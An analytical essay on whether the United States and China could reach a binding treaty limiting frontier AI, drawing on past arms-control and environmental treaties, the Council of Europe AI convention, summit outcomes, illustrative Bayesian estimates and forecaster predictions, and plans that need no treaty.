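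The United States submitted a draft nuclear non-proliferation treaty to the UN's disarmament committee in August 1965, and the Soviet Union submitted its own a month later. The Arms Control Association's *The NPT at 50* records that by August 1967 the two had settled their differences and introduced identical drafts. They, Britain and over 50 other countries signed the treaty on the first day, 1 July 1968, according to the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008). It entered into force in March 1970.

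Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), countries without nuclear weapons had to accept inspections of their civilian nuclear facilities by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), while the five recognised nuclear powers did not. The NPT is therefore good evidence that rivals can agree to restrain other countries, but much weaker evidence that they will restrain themselves. An AI treaty on the same lines would leave the United States and China free to continue developing AI.

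### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention goes further on paper, since it bans a whole class of weapons for every party. Britain submitted a draft in July 1969, and in November President Nixon renounced American biological weapons without waiting for a treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union introduced identical drafts in August 1971, and the convention entered into force in March 1975.

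The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. A party that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, where the suspect may have a veto. The Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme for years after joining, as President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. Governments negotiated a verification system for six years, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001.

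*Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* argues that the convention still provides a legal basis for screening orders of synthetic DNA, but expects governments would struggle to agree on new obligations. This difficulty is a reason to be wary of signing an AI treaty without verification in the hope of adding it later. If a secret AI project needed only a small cluster of chips, it would probably be even easier to hide than a weapons laboratory.

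### Ozone and climate

The two environmental cases both started with a framework convention and added limits in a protocol, but they had very different results.

Chemists warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer. Governments began formal talks in 1982 and adopted the Vienna Convention in March 1985, two months before British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Governments began negotiating limits on CFCs in December 1986 and adopted the Montreal Protocol the following September, before scientists had conclusively shown that CFCs caused the hole.

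The protocol originally required countries to halve their consumption of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Members report what they produce and trade, and must restrict trade in the chemicals with countries outside the protocol. It could enter into force only when at least 11 ratifying parties accounted for two-thirds of world consumption. A broad conference therefore could not bypass the big users, so the United States and the European Community had to reach a bargain too. Miotti's AI treaty, by contrast, would need only two states, of any kind, to enter into force. Earth.Org's *Lessons for COP30* credits the protocol with phasing out 98% of ozone-depleting substances.

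AI chip production depends on a few companies, as CFC production did in the 1980s, and treaty members could refuse to sell chips to outsiders. But chemical companies could sell substitutes for CFCs, while a developer that had to stop building more capable models would have no obvious substitute to sell.

Climate negotiators moved quickly at first. They began in February 1991, less than a year after the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's first report, and had a framework convention in force by March 1994. The convention contained no binding limits on emissions, which helps explain the speed. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set such limits, but only for developed countries.

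Five months before governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol, the US Senate voted 95–0 against any agreement that would limit US emissions without new commitments from developing countries, or that would seriously harm the American economy. The Clinton administration signed the protocol but never submitted it to the Senate. It entered into force in 2005 without the United States and with no limit on China's emissions.

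Expert teams reviewed countries' emissions reports, and a country that missed its target was supposed to make up the excess, plus 30%, in the next period. This penalty was of limited use because a country could avoid it by withdrawing, as Canada did when it was on course to miss its target by a wide margin.

### How long the treaties took

The table shows the time from the first formal negotiations, or the first draft submitted to a negotiating body, to entry into force. "Bargain" means that the main powers settled the text largely between themselves, even if a larger body later discussed it.

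| Agreement | What prompted it | First formal talks | In force | Years | Route | Checks on compliance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baruch Plan | The atomic bomb | June 1946 | Never | – | UN commission; no bargain | Proposed international inspections |
| Partial Test Ban | Fallout, then the Cuban crisis | October 1958 | October 1963 | 4.9 | Bargain | Each side's own monitoring |
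| NPT | Fear of more nuclear states | August 1965 | March 1970 | 4.5 | Bargain | IAEA inspections of non-nuclear states |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Concern about germ warfare | July 1969 | March 1975 | 5.7 | Bargain | None; complaints to the Security Council |
| Vienna Convention | Warnings about CFCs | January 1982 | September 1988 | 6.7 | Broad conference | Reports |
| Montreal Protocol | The same warnings and the ozone hole | December 1986 | January 1989 | 2.1 | Broad conference and bargain | Reports and trade restrictions |
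| Climate convention | Reports of warming | February 1991 | March 1994 | 3.1 | Broad conference | Reports |
| Kyoto Protocol | Weakness of the convention | August 1995 | February 2005 | 9.5 | Broad conference | Reviewed reports and penalties |

The three treaties that came from bargains between the main powers took about 5.0 years on average. The four environmental agreements took about 5.4 years, if Montreal counts as a broad conference. These cases give little reason to think that a bargain is faster than a broad conference.

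The sample is small and consists of famous cases chosen with their outcomes already known. The American–Soviet treaty limiting missile defences took about three years, from 1969 to 1972, and the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea took about 21, from 1973 to 1994. Adding these two would lower the average for bargains to about four and a half years and raise the average for broad conferences to about eight and a half.

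The starting dates are also debatable. The NPT took more than eight years if the count starts with the General Assembly's call for negotiations in 1961. The table probably makes success look more common than it is, because efforts that ended without a treaty are easy to overlook.

Still, none of these treaties took less than two years, and most took four or more. If algorithms keep improving at their recent pace, a compute threshold that negotiators chose at the start of such talks could be badly outdated by the end.

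### Do treaties achieve their aims?

A treaty may enter into force and still fail to achieve its aims. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) is a systematic review of 224 quantitative studies of the effects of treaties among more than two countries. It combined the results of the 82 better-quality studies and found that only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters and security had no measurable effect overall.

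The researchers then compared complaint procedures, oversight, transparency and enforcement, four features that negotiators could include in a treaty outside trade and finance. Only enforcement showed promise. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, explains that enforcement includes financial sanctions and expulsion from a treaty's institutions. The team's published protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, shows that they had planned to compare enforcement mechanisms before seeing the results, so it is less likely that enforcement stood out merely because they tried many comparisons.

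If this finding applies to AI, inspections may achieve little unless members also agree on penalties for violators. Most technical work on AI treaties is about detecting violations, while MIRI's draft is unusual in describing penalties at length.

Treaties had weaker effects as the number of negotiating governments grew, possibly because negotiators softened the text to keep everyone's support, though the evidence for this pattern was only suggestive. Treaties from economic bodies such as the World Trade Organization also did better than those from UN agencies. The forum may explain little of this difference, since trade bodies produce trade treaties, which work well.

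The effects also tended to be larger when researchers measured them from signature rather than from ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that negotiating and signing may change governments' behaviour more than the legal duty does. If so, even a non-binding declaration might do some good. Another explanation is that governments sign when they already intend to change.

This problem of cause and effect affects the whole field because states choose which treaties to join, so a treaty may attract countries that would have behaved well anyway. Simmons and Hopkins, in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005), accept that this bias exists but argue that a treaty can both attract willing states and restrain them afterwards. The bias can also make treaties look harmful. Hoffman's team found that the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with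 more child labour, and Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign such treaties for diplomatic credit.

The Montreal Protocol shows that a treaty can work even when treaties on the same subject have no measurable effect overall. The study also excluded agreements between two countries, so it does not cover a treaty between only the United States and China. Its findings are a good argument for including penalties in an AI treaty, but they do not show that such a treaty would fail.

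### What the AI convention requires

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, describes its AI convention as the first legally binding international treaty in the field. A committee began studying the idea in 2019, and a successor committee started drafting in 2022. The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024.

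According to the convention's text, from the Council of Europe (2024), each party must have measures to:

- keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, and protect elections, courts and other democratic institutions
- provide for transparency, accountability, equality and privacy
- let people complain and challenge decisions when AI significantly affects their rights
- assess and reduce risks, with testing before first use "where appropriate"
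- consider whether certain uses call for a moratorium or ban

Under the last duty, which sounds closest to a binding limit on AI, a government must consider a ban but can decide against it. The other duties could restrict some uses, such as an automated benefits system that discriminates. They do not mention compute thresholds, dangerous capabilities or superintelligence.

Governments also have considerable freedom in how they carry out these duties. For private companies not acting on behalf of a public authority, a party may either apply the convention's principles or take "other appropriate measures", which may include voluntary ones, according to the Council of Europe's explanatory report. Norway has declared that it will apply the principles to companies, while Ukraine has chosen other measures.

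Each party appoints its own independent overseers and reports to a Conference of the Parties within two years of joining. The convention has no international inspectors or penalties, so it lacks enforcement, the one feature that Hoffman and colleagues found promising. A party can leave with three months' notice.

### The three exemptions

A party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, although these must still comply with international law. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) criticises this as a blanket exemption. The convention's explanatory report narrows the exemption somewhat, since a system with both civilian and security uses remains covered for its civilian ones. The convention does not cover national defence at all, because the Council of Europe's statute excludes defence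 matters from its remit.

The exemption for research and development matters most for frontier AI. The convention does not cover systems not yet made available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A company could therefore train a model with 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times MIRI's limit, without breaching the convention. The convention would matter mainly after the model's release, and even then it would not limit how capable the model could be.

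Parties to the convention must share information, where appropriate, about significant risks that arise in research. This could help governments learn of a dangerous model earlier, but it gives them no power to stop its training.

### Who has signed and who has ratified

By mid-2026 the convention had 21 signatories, according to the Dutch government's treaty database (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*): the EU, 15 of the Council's member states, Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. The United States signed under President Biden on the day the convention opened for signature. Canada and Japan signed on 11 February 2025, the second day of the Paris summit.

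Only the EU had ratified the AI convention. The European Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (Sud.ua, *Європа вводить обов’язкові правила для державних органів щодо штучного інтелекту*, in Ukrainian), and the EU ratified on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The EU will apply the convention to companies through its existing AI Act, so ratification probably required little new law.

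The convention needs five ratifications, including three by member states of the Council. It had only one, so it was not in force. The EU is not a member state, so it does not count towards those three. The convention enters into force at least three months after the fifth ratification. If the remaining four had all arrived on 15 December 2026, it would have entered into force on 1 April 2027.

More than four years after drafting began, a treaty with broad exemptions and no penalties still lacked the ratifications it needed to enter into force. This suggests that making a treaty undemanding is not enough to bring it into force quickly. The delay does not show that governments objected to the duties, since national parliaments put off many treaties to deal with more urgent business.

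China took no part in drafting the convention and cannot simply sign it. Only the Council's member states, the EU and the other countries that helped write it can do that. After the convention enters into force, the Council can invite others to join, but only if all existing parties agree.

The preamble allows for "further instruments" on specific issues, so governments could in theory add a protocol on frontier AI. The Council could not extend such a protocol to military systems without going beyond its statute, and China would still need an invitation to join.

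The explanatory report lists the Bletchley Declaration among the political texts that inspired the convention's negotiators. But they had already been drafting for more than a year when governments met at Bletchley, and the convention imposes no duty based on the declaration's warning about catastrophic harm.

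## Whether the summits count against a treaty or only against summits

Three years of summits and UN meetings have produced no binding limit on AI development. Perhaps governments will not accept one in any forum, or perhaps large meetings with a new host each time are a bad place to negotiate one. Which explanation is right matters a lot to anyone whose plans depend on such a limit.

### A test for the evidence

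A treaty is "reachable" here if the United States and China would accept a binding limit on frontier AI within about ten years, given competent negotiation. An event is evidence against a treaty only if it would have been less likely with a treaty reachable than without. A disappointing event that would have happened whether or not a treaty was reachable isn't evidence either way.

Bayes' rule turns this into arithmetic. If T means that a treaty is reachable and E is the event, then

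P(T | E) = P(T) × P(E | T) / [P(T) × P(E | T) + P(not T) × P(E | not T)]

The numbers here are invented for illustration. Suppose that, before considering the summits' retreat from extreme risk, a treaty has a 10% chance of being reachable. Suppose also that the retreat had a 60% chance of happening even if a treaty is reachable, because each host chose its own theme, and a 90% chance if none is. In 1,000 hypothetical cases, a treaty is reachable in 100, and the summits retreat in 60 of those. They also retreat in 810 of the other 900. A treaty is therefore reachable in 60 of the 870 cases with a retreat, or about 7%.

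The United States and China might instead have refused to hold direct talks on limits. Two governments that could accept a limit would rarely refuse, so we can assume the probability of refusal is 0.1 if a treaty is reachable and 0.7 if it is not. By the same calculation, a treaty is reachable in 10 of the 640 remaining worlds, or about 1.6%.

The refusal would be much stronger evidence than the retreat that a treaty is out of reach. The refusal is seven times as likely if no treaty is reachable as if one is, while the retreat is only one and a half times as likely. The two governments would have to discuss a limit with each other before accepting it, but they could accept it even if no summit in Paris or New Delhi had mentioned it.

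By early December 2026, neither government had agreed to such talks or publicly refused them. They had opened a dialogue about risks and incidents, which rivals might want even if they intended to keep racing. President Trump had told reporters in September that the United States is "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. A president who would accept a deal might say that before negotiating, but one who would never accept a deal is more likely to say it. The table includes illustrative numbers for the dialogue and Trump's remark.

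| Event | Chance if a treaty is reachable | Chance if it is not | A 10% estimate becomes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summits stop discussing extreme risk | 0.6 | 0.9 | 7% |
| Washington and Beijing open talks on AI incidents | 0.8 | 0.5 | 15% |
| The American president rules out slowing down | 0.5 | 0.9 | 6% |
| Washington and Beijing refuse direct talks on limits (has not happened) | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.6% |

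Together, the three events that did happen would reduce 10% to about 6%, if each were independent of the others within each kind of world. The result is sensitive to the inputs. Someone who thinks the retreat would have been unusual with a treaty in reach, and gives it a probability of 0.3 instead of 0.6, would go from 10% to below 4% on that event alone. Most of the disagreement about the summits is about that probability.

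### Why the record might count against a treaty

The strongest argument that the summits count against a treaty is that a treaty would ask much more of governments. Governments that can no longer agree on a sentence about catastrophic risk in a declaration that requires almost nothing of them seem unlikely to admit inspectors to their data centres. The United States, which leads in AI, rejected global governance in Paris, in New Delhi, at the UN and in its requests to the G20. Anthropic dropped its promise to stop if it lacked adequate safeguards. The summit texts also lost most of their content on extreme risk as the number of signatories grew.

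CEPA comes close to this view. It argues that the world of Bletchley "has vanished" and that governments now see AI mainly as an economic asset. It expects future summits to be shaped by countries that can offer computing power, training and finance, which would make the summits less likely to focus on extreme risk again. War on the Rocks is pessimistic about AI arms control, but for reasons largely unrelated to summits, such as AI's military value and the difficulty of detecting cheating. Neither publication argues outright that the summits' failure shows that a treaty is out of reach.

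The four American rejections should count as one, or slightly more, because they all came from one administration and anyone who had heard Vice President Vance in Paris could have predicted the other three. Treating them as four separate pieces of evidence, each as strong as the summits' retreat in the example, would lower the example's 10% to about 2%.

They are also better evidence about the near future than about the 2030s, because Trump's term ends in January 2029. But Trump is not the only reason, since President Biden's government signed the Bletchley Declaration and never proposed a binding limit either. The Senate's 95–0 vote before Kyoto suggests that both parties dislike agreements that cost American companies more than their foreign competitors.

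Refusing to sign a summit declaration is weaker evidence against a treaty than it looks, because a declaration offers a government almost nothing in return. A treaty could offer the United States restraint by China, which no summit text did. A government can sensibly refuse a declaration that demands little but is useless to it, and later accept a treaty that demands much more in exchange for something it wants. The United States also signed the New Delhi declaration, and hardly anyone thinks that counts heavily in favour of a treaty, so refusing a weak text should not count heavily against one.

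Anthropic's change of policy is almost no evidence that a treaty is unlikely, because the company would have had the same complaint about its competitors even if governments were five years from a deal.

Trump's remarks about the American lead are a more serious objection. CBS News reports that he put the lead at a year or more, accused the Chinese of wanting to stop American progress, and said of American AI, "I'm not looking to open it up". This objection would apply as much to a private bargain with Xi as to a summit declaration. It is partly an objection to verification, because even a freeze that preserved the American lead would require letting Chinese inspectors see inside American laboratories.

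### Was the forum at fault?

Velasco blamed the format before the Paris summit. She warned that as the agenda grew, hosts with fewer resources would struggle to build on earlier work, and promises on different subjects would accumulate and become hard to track. France then let the work begun at Seoul lapse. Because Velasco made her argument beforehand, it deserves more weight than an excuse made afterwards. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* likewise treats hosting, the choice of participants and agenda-setting as things organisers could improve.

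The hosts chose the summits' themes, but the agenda widened partly because of what the leading powers wanted. If the United States and China had both wanted to discuss limits on frontier AI, France or India would almost certainly have put it on the agenda. A permanent secretariat would not have changed what those powers wanted.

Another explanation is that too many countries took part. *The Window Before the Workarounds*, published by China Focus at the University of California San Diego, argues that tariffs and export controls came too late to discipline an economy whose commercial links were already entrenched. It argues that AI rules could still work because a handful of American laboratories do most of the frontier training, but that this opportunity will not last. This supports negotiating soon and in a small group.

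The meetings between Trump and Xi partly test that idea, since no group could be smaller. At their November meeting in Shenzhen, both sides promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. So a small group is not enough on its own to produce a breakthrough. But half a year is too short to conclude that it doesn't help, especially as the dialogue on AI had barely begun.

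No government proposed a binding limit at any of the four summits, so it is misleading to say that governments there rejected one. But this is only weak evidence that they would have accepted one. Diplomats rarely propose measures they expect to fail, and some may have stayed silent because they already knew the United States would refuse.

The best evidence that the summits were the wrong place is that the United States and China opened their AI dialogue elsewhere, while the Trump administration was still attacking the UN's work on AI. People who support that dialogue disagree about its purpose. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that constrain China's AI development and place "modest constraints on U.S. AI capabilities". Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* objects that this would treat a dialogue about reducing risk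 as an arms control negotiation.

Brookings may be right that asking for limits too early would frighten off both governments. But if the governments follow that advice and their dialogue produces no limits, that will be weak evidence that limits are impossible, because nobody will have asked for them. The summits' failure to produce limits is weak evidence for the same reason.

Slow progress would also be ambiguous. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that limited bureaucratic capacity may hold the dialogue back sooner than mistrust does, because many agencies with overlapping mandates are involved. When Beijing announced the dialogue as a formal summit outcome, Washington at first issued no statement. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that more than six weeks after the two governments announced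 the incident channel, Bessent gave a speech about the plans without saying whether the channel was working.

*US China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes that Trump and Xi use their trade negotiations to agree on a conditional treaty like the one Scholefield and colleagues suggested. Joint controls on computing power would replace those the US now imposes alone, which would give China a concrete reason to sign that the summits never offered. But an AI deal tied to a trade deal could collapse if the trade deal does. The trade truce expires in January, and The Straits Times reports that China's Commerce Ministry has threatened countermeasures against the latest American chip restrictions.

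The forum explains much of what happened to the summit texts, so 0.6 seems more reasonable than 0.3. But it does not explain why neither government has offered a limit in a forum that suits it better.

### The four conditions in 2023 and 2026

Another way to judge the record is by whether the conditions for a binding limit have improved since Bletchley. The scores in this table are rough judgements, where 0 means that a condition is absent, 1 that it is partly met and 2 that it is strong enough to support a treaty.

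| Condition | Bletchley, November 2023 | Score | December 2026 | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The main powers recognise the danger | Both endorse a warning of catastrophic harm | 1 | Both speak of risks and human control, with no shared warning of catastrophe | 1 |
| They accept a legal duty | Neither offers one | 0 | Neither offers one, and Trump rejects costly rules | 0 |
| The United States and China both take part | Both at the summit, but China absent from the testing session | 1 | Dialogue and incident channel, with no limits on the agenda | 1 |
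| Each party can check the others | No method | 0 | Detailed designs and joint tests without China, but no inspection rights | 0 |

The scores are the same in both years. The summits gained and then lost a shared warning, but that warning alone never came close to meeting the four conditions for a treaty. All four are necessary, so the two scores of zero matter more than the total.

Some of these scores are debatable. A stricter judge might give recognition a zero in 2026, since the two governments have not repeated what they signed at Bletchley. However, KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that Trump said on 20 November that the technology "may be too super" and gave this as the reason for agreeing on joint guardrails with Xi. He gave no details or timetable, and in the same briefing he urged communities not to turn away data centres. A more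 generous judge could give verification a 1 for the new designs. Neither change would affect the score for accepting a legal duty.

### What forecasters expect

Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, has run questions on an AI treaty since before the Paris summit. *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024) is about treaties that control or monitor AI development. *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development* is only about whether the US and China will sign one.

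| Date of forecast | Question | By 2030 | By 2035 | By 2040 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 October 2024 | Both are parties | 20% | 30% | 37% |
| 26 December 2024 | Both have signed | 35% | 58% | 70% |
| 4 July 2025 | Both are parties | 19% | 30% | 40% |
| 14 November 2025 | Both are parties | 17% | 26% | 36% |

The forecasts for both countries becoming parties barely changed from before the Paris summit to after it. The 2030 figure fell three points from 20% in 13 months. If the chance of a treaty were the same every year until the start of 2030, having less time left would alone have reduced the figure to about 16%. These forecasters therefore seem to have treated Paris as weak evidence, or to have already expected something like it.

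The figures for signing are much higher. Signing is easier than ratifying, but few people had answered the signing question, so its figures are less reliable. All the figures in the table also overstate the chance of a binding limit, because a treaty that only monitored AI development would count.

On 4 June 2026, Metaculus gave a lower chance, 9%, to the narrower question of whether the United States and China would agree to limit frontier AI development before 2029. Six weeks later, it gave a 35% chance that a new international organisation focused on AI safety, with at least three G7 members, would exist before 2029. Such an organisation could exist without the United States or China, so it is a much easier goal than a limit on the leading developers.

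All of these forecasts predate the autumn talks between Trump and Xi. They also come from small groups of volunteers, whose opinions on a treaty with no close precedent are useful mainly as a check on the reader's own.

### A halt led by the United States and China

Plans for a halt that begins with the two leading powers never relied on the summits, so the summits' failure hardly affects them. Two examples are the draft by Scher and colleagues and the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*. *Total research transparency would be nice*, published by Planned Obsolescence, describes Plan A as, at the most basic level, an arms control deal. If that is right, the objections in War on the Rocks apply directly to Plan A.

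Plan A is less restrictive than MIRI's halt in some ways. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (80,000 Hours, 2026), the plan would let AI keep improving more slowly until systems outperformed the best human experts in the mid-2030s, then pause development. Superintelligence would arrive around 2040, or later if alignment remained unsolved. Each country would regulate its own companies, and the others would check that it did.

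The plan also has two demanding conditions. Developers would have to publish what they do in their research data centres, including how they train models. Each side would also have to be able to destroy the other's new computing capacity if the deal collapsed, so that neither could use it to race ahead. This would rely on either remote off switches or data centres in third countries, such as American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada.

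Trump's recent positions conflict with both conditions. He does not want to open up American AI, and KJZZ reports that he announced penalties for companies that try to build data centres outside the United States. These positions are better reasons to doubt that he would accept Plan A than anything his delegates said at a summit, though a successor could reverse them.

Cost seems to be a smaller obstacle. Plan A estimates that about 99% of the relevant computing power sits in large data centres that countries could declare. The initial verification hardware would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new site. Plan A still puts the chance that something like it will happen at only 5–20%. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its authors, puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if it does.

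His comparison with the Non-Proliferation Treaty is more encouraging. Nuclear weapons were unlikely to harm the country that owned them, whereas a developer could lose control of its own AI. A leading power therefore has a selfish reason to limit AI, but had no such reason to limit nuclear weapons, so nuclear history makes the prospects of an AI treaty look somewhat worse than they are. But this reason will only motivate leaders who believe they could lose control.

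Timing may be the worst problem. In the interview, a president decides in 2028 or 2029 whether to pursue Plan A, while Kokotajlo's median estimate for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028. Most of the earlier treaties took four years or more, so on his timetable the two governments would have to act through executive agreements or matching national laws long before a treaty entered into force.

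Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, a plan that depends more on votes in Congress than on declarations at summits. He argues that Chinese progress depends largely on American progress, so slowing one would slow the other. This is compatible with the estimate that China would catch up within about six months of an American pause, because China could copy its way to the frontier quickly and then slow down once it had no one to copy. How much it would slow down is uncertain, so the American government would be taking a large risk.

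### Law built on scientific consensus

The record counts much more heavily against the hope that shared scientific understanding will gradually lead to binding law. If that process worked as its supporters expect, governments should have made firmer commitments as the evidence improved. Between 2023 and 2026, researchers produced two editions of the *International AI Safety Report* and a first report from the UN panel, while the summit texts became weaker. That sequence is less likely if scientific evidence drives commitments than if it does not.

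Three years is a short time, and the change of American government would have disrupted any process. But the climate convention, which quickly followed a scientific assessment, set no binding limits on emissions, and the Council of Europe's AI convention sets none on the capability of models. The gradual route can produce law that lacks the binding limits a halt requires.

Scientific work could still help once the two powers had decided to make a bargain. Finke argues that it remains unclear under what conditions governments should relax a limit. If the United States announced that superintelligence had become safe to build, China might suspect that an American company was ready to build it. A scientific body with members from both countries could at least give them a common assessment to argue about. It would also help at the start, when the parties had to define which abilities were dangerous.

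People who work on the gradual route should therefore judge a meeting by whether it produces something negotiators could use, such as an agreed test or a list of dangerous abilities, rather than by how many governments endorse the final text.

### Plans that need no treaty

Some plans for reducing the risk assume much less cooperation. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, ranks several by how much political will they require. His own Plan A, which is separate from the AI Futures Project's, relies on strong international cooperation to allow ten years of safety work. The others do not need a treaty:

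- Under Plan B, the US government secures a lead of one to three years and uses it for safety.
- Under Plan C, the leading company spends a lead of two to nine months on making its systems safe before it hands work over to them.
- Under Plan D, few people at the company care, and a small team does what it can with limited computing power.

The summits cannot count against plans that never relied on foreign governments. They make such plans relatively more attractive, because work that is useful only with a treaty is worth less if a treaty is less likely. In the illustrative example, the summits' retreat would reduce the value of that work by about 30%, which is a reason to move some effort elsewhere. A refusal by both powers to discuss limits would reduce it by about 85%, which might be a reason to stop the work.

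These plans also have difficulties. If Trump's estimate is right, the American lead is just long enough for Plan B, but a lead of around six months would be too short. In that case the United States would have to extend its lead, probably by tightening export controls, which would make Beijing more suspicious of any later proposal for a joint limit. Plan C requires a company to voluntarily give up months of advantage. Anthropic says it would delay a model if it had clear evidence that no competitor was close behind, but a competitor two months behind would be too close to meet that condition.

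A government could also take control of a developer. In June 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave a 23% chance that the US government would control an American AI company or project before 2029, compared with 9% for an agreement with China to limit frontier AI. Such control might make Plan B easier, or it might just turn the race into a government project.

Some work is useful with or without a treaty. Kokotajlo's near-term proposals include whistleblower protections, chip tracking, and a rule that companies use 80% of their computing power to serve customers and at most 20% for research and development. He also wants engineers to build and test verification devices now. A single country could adopt all of these measures, and inspectors could use the devices and chip records later if the United States and China ever agreed on a limit.
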